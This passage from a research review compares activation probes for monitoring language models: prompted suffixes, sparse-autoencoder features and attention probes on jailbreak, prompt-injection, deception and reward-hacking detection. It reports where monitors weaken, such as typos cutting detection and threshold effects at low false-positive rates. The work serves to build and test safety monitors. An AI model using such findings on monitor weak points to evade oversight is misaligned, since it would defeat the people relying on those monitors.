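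In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how much time and memory a 30-token suffix adds on Llama-3.1-8B. When requests were processed one at a time, the suffix added less than 4 milliseconds. In batches of 32 requests, it increased processing time by 71 milliseconds (35%) for prompts of about 75 tokens and by 135 milliseconds (3%) for prompts of about 1,530 tokens. The suffix also takes up 3.75 megabytes of cache memory per request.

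Branching changes the prompt's context as well as the compute required. The suffix follows a live conversation in its original format, whereas Tillman and Mossing's question follows a quoted passage. Results for one arrangement may not carry over exactly to the other.

### A suffix helps even without a question

David and colleagues introduced their branching suffix to deal with typos. They found that a single typo rotates the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees, although the model still understands the request. The disturbance falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. A probe that reads the end of the user's message is therefore vulnerable to typos in the last few words.

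In the main test, about three small typing errors per message reduced the share of malicious prompts the probe caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A probe retrained to read the end of an added neutral suffix, which did not mention the monitoring task, caught 99.3% of malicious prompts without the errors and 98.7% with them.

The neutral suffix also helped on unfamiliar data. David and colleagues trained probes on all but one of their datasets, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The suffix raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5%. On the seven datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts, it raised the share of malicious prompts caught from 38.9% to 47.2%. However, the suffix no longer protected against typos. On these seven datasets, typos lowered the probe's performance by 4.5 percentage points with the suffix and 3.5 without it.

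These results complicate claims about task-specific prompts. If text unrelated to the task improves a probe, comparing a prompted probe with an ordinary one cannot show how much of the gain comes from the question in the prompt.

### Which part of the prompt does the work?

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tried to separate the effects of a task-specific prompt's ingredients. Both work at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. They wrote a "ladder" of suffixes in which each step adds one ingredient. The suffixes are similar in length and all begin with "CRITICAL REMINDER". The lowest step states an unrelated fact about the ocean. The next tells the model to read the message carefully, and the one after that tells it to make a yes-or-no kind of decision in ordinary prose. The remaining suffixes tell the model to start its response by classifying the input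 by grammar, by length, with the meaningless labels A and B, or, at the top of the ladder, as malicious or benign.

David and Fomin tested the suffixes on three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, using 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input to hijack a model), harmful requests and ordinary prompts. Nine of the benchmarks contain malicious examples. For each of these nine, they trained a probe without that benchmark and measured how well the probe ranked the benchmark's malicious examples above a fixed pool of harmless prompts. The table gives the average change in AUROC compared with no suffix, in hundredths.

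| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Decide, in prose | +2.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The malicious-or-benign suffix improved the AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark. Three of the five exceptions were on Qwen. The A-or-B suffix did about as well on average, even though it gives no hint of what the monitor is meant to detect. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify changes the activation more than the named criterion does.

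The probe still learns about malice from its labelled examples, so the suffix only has to make malice easier to find at the last token. An instruction to classify the whole input may be enough to make the model summarize it at that token. The instruction may also trigger something specific to safety, such as the model's trained tendency to judge whether to refuse. David and Fomin suggest trying the same suffix on an unrelated property, such as the type of task, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

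The table also suggests that not every classification task helps. Sorting by length made the Llama probe worse, while sorting by grammar made it better, and nobody has explained why. The claim that A-or-B labels work as well as the real ones relies on a statistical test that allowed a difference of up to 2 points, which is more than half of the gain on Llama. The real labels may still add something.

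### How far the result goes

David and Fomin consider a neutral suffix the stricter baseline, and use the instruction to read carefully. Classification suffixes outperform it in 38 of 52 comparisons. On Llama, the neutral suffix's average effect in the table is near zero because large gains and losses offset each other. It raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 on one benchmark of harmful requests and lowered it from 0.83 to 0.63 on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a secret from a model. On the other eight benchmarks, the neutral suffix gained 1.9 points on average and the malicious-or-benign suffix 4.2, so nearly half of the gain also came with a suffix that doesn't mention classes.

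The criterion matters much more at the low false-positive rates that a working monitor needs. At a 1% false-positive rate, the Llama probe caught 31% of malicious examples with no suffix, 51% with the malicious-or-benign suffix, and 22% with the A-or-B suffix. The AUROC can rise while the share of attacks caught falls, because the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring 1% of harmless prompts. If a few of those score very high, the threshold rises and the monitor misses attacks that it ranks above almost all harmless prompts.

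On Gemma, the suffix with the real labels helped by 24 percentage points at this threshold, and the one with A and B helped by 18. On Qwen, the two helped about equally, by 4 or 5 points. David and Fomin warn that results at a single strict threshold are noisy, but the real labels beat A and B on all nine benchmarks for both Llama and Gemma. David and Fomin advise builders to name the real classes and keep the description broad, since a preliminary test suggested that wording tailored to particular benchmarks does worse on other kinds of text.

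Qwen's small gains have at least two possible causes. First, its probe already had an average AUROC of about 0.94 without a suffix, so it had little room to improve. Gains were generally smaller where the starting score was higher, which is partly inevitable because AUROC cannot exceed 1, but this pattern was weak within Qwen's results. Second, unlike Llama, Qwen ran in a mode that produces reasoning before the answer. The experiment can't separate the effect of this mode from the effects of other differences between the models.

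Adding a suffix also helps probes that combine all tokens. David and Fomin tested four such designs, including attention probes, at two layers in each model. With five suffixes, this made 120 comparisons, and the suffix improved the AUROC in 110 of them. However, those suffixes include the ocean fact and the instruction to read carefully, neither of which asks for a classification. Averaged over the four designs at Llama's main layer, the ocean fact raised the AUROC by 1.5 points and the malicious-or-benign suffix raised it by 1.9. On Qwen, the ocean fact did slightly better than the malicious-or-benign suffix. For these probes, then, there is little evidence that the suffix must ask for a classification.

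David and Fomin looked for a cause in the geometry of the activations. For each source of attacks, they computed the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average malicious one. On Gemma without a suffix, these directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.18, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. With a classification suffix, the similarity rose to 0.90, so a probe trained on some attacks should work better on others. This explanation fits Gemma well but doesn't explain Llama. Llama's directions already transferred well between sources without a suffix, yet its single-token probe gained the most from adding one.

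### Where wording matters more

When prompts are used to create a probe's training examples, their wording can account for most of the variation in the probe's performance. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied deception probes trained on pairs of examples. Each pair contains the same factual statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two apart. They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7% and the facts for 2.5%. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

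When instructions are used to create the labels, the instruction defines what the probe learns. If it describes bluffing, the positive examples are activations of a model told to bluff, and the probe may miss a lie told under pressure. In prompted probing, labelled passages define the target, and the suffix only affects how easily the probe can find it. If the labels are good, the suffix therefore needs less careful wording than an instruction used to create labels. However, the suffix must still name the real classes when false alarms have to be rare.

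## Do prompts and sparse autoencoder features work better together than apart?

Prompted probes and SAE probes both often improve on a plain last-token probe. Tillman and Mossing found in April 2025 that these improvements largely overlap when a monitor uses both a prompt and SAE features. They tested the combination on only one model and one category of harmful text, and no later study appears to have repeated the test on a monitoring task. Research on related questions gives some idea of how far the result extends.

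### Four tasks for one model

Tillman and Mossing took all their activations from an older snapshot of ChatGPT's GPT-4o and built four detection tasks. Two of the tasks use 2,610 passages that experts labelled by hand for several kinds of restricted content. Tillman and Mossing chose harassment and violence for these two tasks because both categories had relatively many positive examples.

The third task is to tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. It uses SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI selected because they were hard for GPT-4o. The model answered each question five times, and a language model marked the answers using an answer key. Tillman and Mossing kept only the questions that the model answered correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times, then drew 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, half with correct answers. The fourth task is to tell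 favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using about 10,000 from the website Rotten Tomatoes.

For each task, they set aside about a fifth of the data for testing.

| Task | Positive test examples | Negative test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 149 | 373 |
| Violence | 222 | 300 |
| Right answers | 1,013 | 1,017 |
| Favourable reviews | 871 | 835 |

They trained each probe on increasingly large portions of the remaining data and measured its AUROC on the same test examples each time. The harassment and violence training sets always had equal numbers of positive and negative passages. If the training data had the same mix as the test data, about 600 positive passages were available for harassment, so even the "high-data" results come from fairly small training sets.

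The SAE needed 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations, far more text than any probe needed. Tillman and Mossing added no texts chosen for the four monitoring tasks and used the same SAE for all of them.

The zero-shot monitor's score was the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Its template put the question both before and after the passage, while the prompted probes had the question only at the end. If repeating the question had any effect, it probably favoured the zero-shot monitor.

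### How each method did alone

Prompted probes needed the fewest labels. They beat plain last-token probes by the widest margin when training examples were scarce, and SAE probes caught up with them as the training set grew. This fits the argument that asking the model a question leaves the probe less to learn from its training examples.

The advantage with few labels may be smaller in practice. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that earlier studies, including this one, simulated a shortage of labels by cutting both classes equally. A real operator may have three examples of a rare misbehaviour and thousands of ordinary conversations. They compared balanced training sets with sets that kept all available negative examples, using their five best probe designs. With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam emails and 0.055 for dishonest answers.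 With 50 to 150 positives, the average gains were 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for dishonest answers.

Ordinary data that takes no effort to label might therefore provide part of the benefit of a prompt when labels are scarce. But Tyagi and Heimersheim tested no prompted probes, which might benefit from extra negatives just as much. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 3 percentage points with few positives and 6 with more.

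Zero-shot prompting was a strong baseline that needed no labels. With enough training data, every kind of probe could beat it, but they did so by a wide margin only on SimpleQA, where the prompt asked the model whether its answer was right.

The way Tillman and Mossing selected the SimpleQA questions may explain some of that gap. They kept only questions with five right or five wrong answers, so every answer to a question has the same label. A probe could do well by learning which questions are about subjects the model knows poorly, without judging the answer. The test questions weren't in the training data, so the probe couldn't memorise them, but it could still learn what obscure questions have in common. This would be useful for predicting errors, but it is a different skill from recognising a false statement.

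Tillman and Mossing put between 1 and 32 labelled examples into the prompt and found no improvement on any task. On harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the model's answers worse. Passages in those two tasks often run to hundreds of tokens, and they suggest that the model may have handled the long prompts badly. They also say that the examples may have contained little the model could use, and that better prompts might change the result. For this model, at least, labelled examples were more useful for training a probe than for prompting.

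### New languages and conversation formats

Tillman and Mossing tested probes under distribution shift on the harassment and violence passages, which include several languages and both single messages and longer conversations. They trained one set of probes only on English passages and tested it on passages in other languages. For the other shift, they trained probes on one format, single messages or conversations, and tested them on the other. The two categories and two shifts gave four comparisons.

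For each training-set size, they plotted performance on unfamiliar passages against performance on familiar ones. By this standard, a method generalises well if it scores high on unfamiliar passages for a given score on familiar ones. If, for example, an SAE probe scores 0.92 on English and 0.85 on other languages, while a plain probe scores 0.88 and 0.85, the SAE probe generalises worse because its score drops more. But the two probes work equally well on the other languages. An operator choosing a monitor for other languages should compare the scores on those languages directly.

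SAE probes generalised worse than plain last-token probes in two of the four comparisons, while prompted probes did at least as well as the plain probes in all four. The differences were clearest when probes trained on English were tested on other languages, where prompted probes did relatively well and SAE probes did poorly. Prompted probes may have done better there because the question and expected answer stay in English whatever the language of the passage, which could make the last-token activations vary less between languages.

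The methods performed more similarly when the conversation format changed. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this change. The main text and a figure caption describe a move from single messages to conversations, but according to the main text, the probes were also trained on the "Chat" portion, which it defines as the conversations. The direction matters for applying the result because Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones.

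Some probes scored higher on the unfamiliar passages than on the familiar ones, perhaps because the unfamiliar passages were easier to classify. Each comparison also uses only part of a 522-passage test set. The results favour prompts over SAE features under these shifts, but they cover only two categories from one dataset, which is too little to support a general rule.

### Testing the combination

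Prompted probing already combines asking the model a question with training a probe. In an announcement on the forum LessWrong, Tillman and Mossing wrote that this combination improves on either part alone. They then tested whether SAE features could improve a prompted probe further.

Tillman and Mossing tried two ways of combining prompts with SAE features, both of which start from the passage with the monitoring question attached. The first uses the highest value of each SAE feature over all tokens, and the second uses the SAE's pre-activations at the last token only. They show results for harassment, which they say they chose as an illustration. Neither combination brought a substantial gain. An SAE probe with max-pooling and no prompt roughly matched the better of the two, so adding the question to it increased the computation for almost no benefit.

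The test could have missed a small gain from combining prompts and features. At an AUROC of 0.9, a test set of 149 positive and 373 negative passages gives a standard error of about 0.018. Methods tested on the same passages share much of this error, so the difference between their scores is more precise than either score. Even so, the test can rule out a large gain more reliably than a gain of 0.01.

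The two designs also left little room for improvement from combining prompts with features. A last-token probe on pre-activations is linear in the raw activation, so with a prompt it can represent only what an ordinary prompted probe already can.

Max-pooling has a different problem. Because the question comes after the passage, it adds only the features active on its own tokens. Those tokens include the word "harassment", which may activate a harassment feature no matter what the passage contains. If the word gives that feature a value of 3.0, a hostile passage with a highest value of 2.1 and a harmless passage with a value of 0 both end up with 3.0, and the probe can't use the feature to distinguish them. Tillman and Mossing describe pooling over all tokens, which would include the question, but they don't report whether the question hid differences between passages in this way.

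A more direct test would train one probe on both the pooled features from the passage alone and the prompted activation from the last token. If that probe were no better than one trained on either set alone, the two sources would probably contain the same useful information. Tillman and Mossing report no such test with SAE features.

They did run a similar test with the model's own answer, which a prompted probe provides without extra computation. They trained a prompted probe, froze it, and gave its output to a second classifier together with the difference between the model's "Yes" and "No" scores. The second classifier did about as well as the better of its two inputs. The model computes its answer from later layers at the same token that the probe reads, so each input may have added little to the other. The combined classifier could still be useful to an operator who doesn't know in advance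 which input will be better on a new task.

### Do they gather the same information?

Tillman and Mossing suggest that max-pooling SAE features approximates the effect of the question, because both collect information scattered across the passage. If both methods recover the same information, using the second after the first should add little, as happened with harassment.

The explanation fits harassment because the evidence is usually in the words of the passage. It may not fit tasks where the question makes the model use knowledge it didn't use while reading, because pooling can't recover that knowledge. Tillman and Mossing doubt that this limitation matters much, because prompted and unprompted methods performed similarly. For SimpleQA, that similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe could predict the labels from the factual question alone. A stacking test on statements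 whose truth doesn't depend on the subject would be a better check.

Later work on raw activations allows a partial test of this explanation. David and Fomin tested suffixes with both last-token probes and attention probes. Like max-pooling, an attention probe can gather evidence from the whole passage. If a suffix only helped the model gather that same evidence, it should add little to an attention probe. The table gives the average AUROC with and without the malicious-or-benign suffix, over their nine benchmarks that contain malicious examples.

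| Model | Last token | Last token with suffix | Attention probe | Attention probe with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.953 |
| Qwen | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| Gemma | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.956 |

The gains partly overlap. On Llama, the suffix alone adds 3.9 points to the last-token score and the attention probe alone adds 3.1, but together they add 5.6, less than the sum of 7. The combination beats the better single method by 1.7 points on Llama, 0.6 on Qwen and 0.7 on Gemma. Gains of this size would have been hard to detect in the harassment test.

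However, much of the extra gain does not come from naming the task. The attention probes scored 0.944 on Llama, 0.960 on Qwen and 0.948 on Gemma when the suffix was an unrelated fact about the ocean. The result also depends on the layer, since the malicious-or-benign suffix lowered the attention probe's score from 0.968 to 0.949 at the other layer David and Fomin tried on Qwen. Their experiments did not include SAE features, so they show only that using a suffix together with a way of combining tokens can help slightly more than using either alone.

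### Near misses with SAE features

Among later papers, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* comes closest to testing prompts with SAE features, though its task is rating summaries rather than monitoring for harm. It used a Gemma 3 model and a Qwen 3.5 model, each with 27 billion parameters, to rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each prompt defined one of these criteria. Probes on the SAE features at the last token before the model's rating were then used to predict the ratings of human experts.

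The study measured agreement with the experts using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Probes on 42 to 87 selected features did better than probes on the full activation in seven of eight combinations of model and criterion. The largest gain was 0.08, for Qwen on consistency. The other six gains were about 0.02 or less, well within measurement uncertainty.

These gains seem to come more from selecting features than from the SAE itself. Probes that used every active feature did no better than probes on the full activation in any of the eight cases. The selected features were those that responded more often to good summaries or more often to bad ones in the training data, and the raw activations had no comparable selection step. With only 1,280 training summaries and more than 5,000 dimensions, any sensible way of reducing the number of inputs might have helped.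 The study also had no condition without a prompt, so it can't show how much the criterion in the prompt contributed.

It does give a clear example of how a trained probe can correct a zero-shot answer. Gemma's and Qwen's own fluency ratings agreed with the experts' less than chance would predict, with alphas of −0.42 and −0.11, while probes on the selected features reached 0.56 and 0.60. The prompt may have caused part of the failure, since it included an instruction to look for formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. A zero-shot answer follows the question as written, but a probe can learn the annotators' intended criteria from their labels.

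In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used both a monitoring question and SAE features to study prompt injections, but they didn't train a probe on the combination. They had the small model Gemma-2-2B read records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained an injected instruction, and ended each record by asking whether it should be flagged. They trained their probes on features from the last token of the suspicious text, which came before the question, so the question couldn't affect those features.

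Luo and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether questions and features use the same information. They combined the SAE features that their probes relied on most into one direction, then shifted the activation at the end of the question in that direction. If the model's answer depends on the information in those features, the shift should make "yes" more likely. With ordinary SAEs, the effect was small or negative. It was consistently positive only for the slowest features of an SAE they designed, in which each feature keeps part of its previous value from one token to the next.

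This suggests that an ordinary SAE probe and the model's answer may rely on partly different information, in which case combining them could help more. The evidence is weak, though, because a direction found at the end of an injected instruction may represent something else at the end of a question. The push would then fail even if the probe and the answer relied on the same information.

### Choosing by budget

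If a prompt and SAE features do much the same job, an operator can choose whichever takes fewer resources to provide. Tillman and Mossing's recommendations depend on how much labelled data and computation are available.

Without labelled data, zero-shot prompting is a good starting point if the operator has enough computation for it. With plenty of labelled data, a probe should do better. Tillman and Mossing recommend a prompted probe if the operator can run the prompt on every passage, since it needs fewer labels and generalised well in their tests. Otherwise, they recommend an SAE probe, which needs most of its computation for a single training run before the monitor goes into use. An operator without enough computation for either should use a plain probe and collect more labels, because the plain probe's performance improved strongly with more data.

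The recommendation to use SAE probes rests on a comparison with weak baselines. The raw-activation probes in the experiment read only the last token or took the maximum of each dimension, which is a poor fit for raw activations. Tillman and Mossing also tried averaging the activations after scaling them to equal length, but this did much worse than reading the last token. They didn't test an attention probe, which needs neither an SAE nor a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues added attention probes to their baselines, the share of datasets on which max-pooled SAE probes won fell by more than half. An operator who wants to avoid the overhead of a prompt should try an attention probe before training an SAE.

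The zero-shot results are probably lower than a current model could achieve. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording their questions, and GPT-4o answered without reasoning first. Reasoning might help zero-shot prompting most, though it could also help probes by adding relevant information to the activations.

Tillman and Mossing also left out a common alternative, fine-tuning a separate model for the monitoring task. They mention informally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger and different dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. They therefore expect their results to matter most where nobody plans to train a dedicated monitor for each task. One possible case they give is detecting misalignment in a highly capable model.

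## Do sparse autoencoder features detect concepts better than raw activations?

When test data resemble the training data, SAE probes usually do slightly worse than good raw-activation probes. The main evidence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared the two on 113 datasets. Some other papers report that SAE features do better, but they either used a poorer method of combining tokens for the raw-activation probe or didn't test a raw-activation probe.

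### Why features might help

SAE features usually lose some of the information in the raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected little benefit from SAE probes when good labels are plentiful, but thought the features might help when labels are scarce or unreliable.

An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, so a linear probe trained on 20 passages can almost always separate the two classes perfectly. It can do so in countless ways, many of which fail on new passages. A probe that uses only 16 meaningful sparse autoencoder features has fewer ways to overfit. However, the builder has to pick those 16 from 16,000 or more using the same 20 labels, and some will separate the classes only by coincidence.

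### The test on 113 datasets

The datasets cover varied yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline was on the front page, whether a tweet is happy, whether a place is in Manhattan and whether one sentence follows from another. Passages range from 5 to 1,024 tokens. Under standard conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues used up to 1,024 training examples with balanced classes.

They gave the raw activations five methods:

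- logistic regression
- logistic regression on a smaller number of dimensions, found by principal component analysis
- nearest neighbours, which labels a passage by the most similar training passages
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

All the SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 features, taken from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features in total. In the main experiments, every method used only the last token.

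Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the five methods improves results. For each dataset, they trained every available method, picked the one with the highest AUROC on validation data (examples set aside for choosing between methods), and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the choices, and took the difference in test AUROC as the benefit of having SAE probes available. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, with each method as an arrow.

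Adding an SAE probe to the available methods can lower the test score when the method is chosen by its validation score. For example, if the best raw-activation method scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88, the SAE probe is chosen and the test score falls from 0.90 to 0.88.

Under standard conditions, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes did clearly better on a few individual datasets, which hadn't happened with Gemma, but they again gave no significant advantage overall.

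Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the test is biased against SAE probes, because adding several at once gives them several chances to do well on validation data by luck. But SAE probes also had a lower average test AUROC than logistic regression when the two were compared directly, so the selection procedure doesn't explain the result.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the training data worse in three ways. They reduced the number of examples in steps from 1,024 to 2, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. In a fourth condition, they tested distribution shift by changing the kind of test data.

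They used the same selection test for scarce and unbalanced data. That test doesn't work with wrong labels, because the validation labels are wrong too, so in that case they compared logistic regression on raw activations with a single SAE probe on 128 features, and tested both on correct labels.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of any of the three problems, and the results on Llama were similar. This was true even though the procedure picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, most often when the training set was very small or very unbalanced. With very few examples, many methods get a perfect validation score, and the procedure broke such ties in favour of SAE probes, so the high number of picks doesn't show that they worked well.

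These results overturned the team's earlier findings. In a blog post based on a two-week project with about 60 datasets, they had reported that SAE probes beat the raw-activation methods in 27% of combinations of dataset and training-set size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the labels wrong, SAE probes could outperform those methods on more than 40% of the datasets. The team recommended SAE probes for scarce or mislabelled data.

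The full study used more datasets, other SAEs and a stricter way of choosing between methods, so it's hard to say which change mattered most. The choice of SAE may have been part of the problem, because the post used the one that most often beat the baselines on test data. This favours an SAE that happened to do well on those examples.

The earlier win rates were also a poor measure of usefulness. SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when training sets were small. Winning 35% of the time helps an operator only if the operator can predict when the SAE probe will win, and validation scores predicted this poorly.

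Some other ways to cope with scarce labels don't need an SAE. Tyagi and Heimersheim started with 1 to 10 spam emails and had a language model write more. Doubling the number of examples this way raised the AUROC of their five best probes by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Making 10 or 20 times as many examples lowered performance, probably because the probes began to learn the language model's style.

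### How a weak baseline can mislead

Bricken and colleagues had reported slightly better results for features, using max-pooling for both features and raw activations. This looks like equal treatment, but max-pooling suits features much better than raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave raw activations a more suitable way of combining tokens, the attention probe:

score = Σₜ αₜ (v·xₜ), where αₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

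Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and training finds the vectors q and v. The product v·xₜ is the token's score, as in an ordinary linear probe. The product q·xₜ determines the token's weight αₜ, and the weights add up to 1. The probe averages the token scores if q is zero and puts nearly all the weight on one token if q is large.

In the earlier example with activations (2, −2) and (1, 3), max-pooling lost the violence signal at the first token. An attention probe with q and v both equal to (1, −1), the direction of violence, preserves it. The first token scores 4 and gets 99.75% of the weight, while the second scores −2 and gets 0.25%, so the weighted total is about 3.99.

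An attention probe on Gemma-2-9B has 7,168 weights, twice as many as a plain linear probe, while computing 128 SAE features takes about 459,000 encoder weights. Kramár and colleagues credit Kantamneni and colleagues with introducing the attention probe and use a larger version for Gemini. This version passes each activation through a small neural network and then adds up the results of several sets of q and v. Kramár and colleagues also show that the monitor doesn't have to recompute all the attention weights each time the model writes a new token.

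Max-pooling raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the pooled SAE probes could use the whole passage while their competitors still read only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added attention probes, so that both kinds of probe could use either the last token or all tokens combined, the share fell to 8.7%.

The table gives the AUROC on five datasets where the methods differ noticeably. The SAE probes use an SAE with about 408 features active per token.

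| Dataset | Raw, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, max-pooled | Raw, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Sentence pairs with no clear relation | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

For hate speech, the max-pooled SAE probe beats the last-token raw probe by 0.066, but the attention probe beats both. Most of the SAE's apparent benefit therefore came from using the whole passage rather than only the last token. The SAE probe still scores higher on digestive diseases, though all the scores for that concept are low.

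The percentages 2.2%, 19.6% and 8.7% correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets for which Kantamneni and colleagues list individual scores. The low win rates partly reflect easy tasks, since the plain last-token probe already scores 0.99 or more on 21 of the datasets, where no other method could win by much. Even so, the attention probe scores higher than the max-pooled SAE probe in the table on 25 of the 46 datasets and lower on 11, with 10 ties.

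Attention probes aren't always the best choice for raw activations either. On the same 46 datasets, they score below the plain last-token probe 21 times and above it 18 times. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested them on activations described by their distances to 600 reference points, a format meant to let one probe work on several models. There, attention probes did consistently worse than a linear probe on the average over tokens, though the two performed about equally well on ordinary activations from a single model. One suggested reason for the gap is that an attention probe also has to learn which tokens matter, which is hard if positive examples are rare.

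### The favourable results

Bricken and colleagues found only a modest advantage for features. In their first experiment, on a model with 18 layers, max-pooled features performed about as well as raw activations on synthetic bioweapons prompts, or slightly better. In a second, with an SAE of 1 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, max-pooled features did best on the synthetic prompts, but raw activations were slightly ahead on the "human" dataset. They call raw activations a strong baseline and say they may be preferable where performance matters more than the specific benefits of features.

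They found that features had a clearer advantage when used in decision trees, which classify a passage through a series of yes-or-no tests. Trees built on features beat trees built on raw activations. But this comparison also suits features, since each test uses only one input. Both kinds of tree did worse than logistic regression.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim for SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested three versions of Gemma 2 on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They summed each feature's strength over all tokens in a passage, then set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They then fitted a logistic regression to all the features, without selecting a subset first.

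They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that are positive with the share of positive passages that the monitor flags. A perfect score is 1. On toxic text, their SAE probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 across different amounts of training data, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations. The advantage was less clear when they averaged scores over layers and languages, including tests on languages absent from the training data. Using all the features produced the highest individual scores, but using 10 to 50 selected features produced a higher average.

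Gallifant and colleagues also tried to predict whether a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model would answer a question correctly. SAE probes reached an F1 above 0.8 when the question came with the right background text, but did much worse when that text was altered. Features from the 2-billion-parameter model worked nearly as well as the larger model's own, so a small model might help monitor a larger one.

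However, the SAE probes in this study used every token, while the raw-activation baseline used only the last one and the other baseline used word counts, weighted by how distinctive each word is. The experiment therefore can't separate how much of the gain came from the features and how much came from using every token.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether replacing feature strengths with 0 or 1 explained the disagreement, and found that it made their pooled SAE probes worse. But they max-pooled 128 selected features, while Gallifant and colleagues summed all the features. Nobody has yet compared Gallifant and colleagues' full method with an attention probe on the same safety datasets, so it could still do better there.

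### Would better SAEs close the gap?

SAE probes might do poorly because of flaws in current SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to compare eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) reports that in many models, a few dimensions take extremely large values at certain tokens. A single direction can then account for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations, so an SAE can score well while reconstructing little else. In one Qwen model, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside this direction. The paper proposes removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards.

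The remedy reduced the error outside the dominant direction by up to 34% but hardly affected probes. The paper tested eight models on four tasks: film review sentiment, product review sentiment, news article topics, and emotions. With 20 features, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every model.

The paper also compared SAE probes with raw-activation probes, giving both the average over the first 64 tokens, which avoids the mismatch in Gallifant and colleagues' work. Raw-activation probes were more accurate in all eight models, even when the SAE probe used 100 features. Their lead over the ordinary SAEs ranged from about 1 point in GPT-2 to about 4 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and most of that lead remained after the remedy was applied. Very large activations also probably don't explain the results on the 113 datasets, because the paper found little of this distortion in the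 two published SAE families that Kantamneni and colleagues used.

The concepts in such datasets are human categories, which may not match the concepts a model uses. An SAE could find the model's own concepts perfectly and still do badly on front-page headlines. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. Raw-activation probes detected these features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. The probes were trained on about 1.6 million labeled activations, far more than a real monitor would have. The result shows that current SAEs lose information about concepts known to be present, but it doesn't show how the two methods compare when labels are scarce.

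### Monitoring while the model writes

Two papers from 2026 apply SAE features to text as a model generates it. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its answers are scored instead of doing the task properly. They fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families, training one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking.

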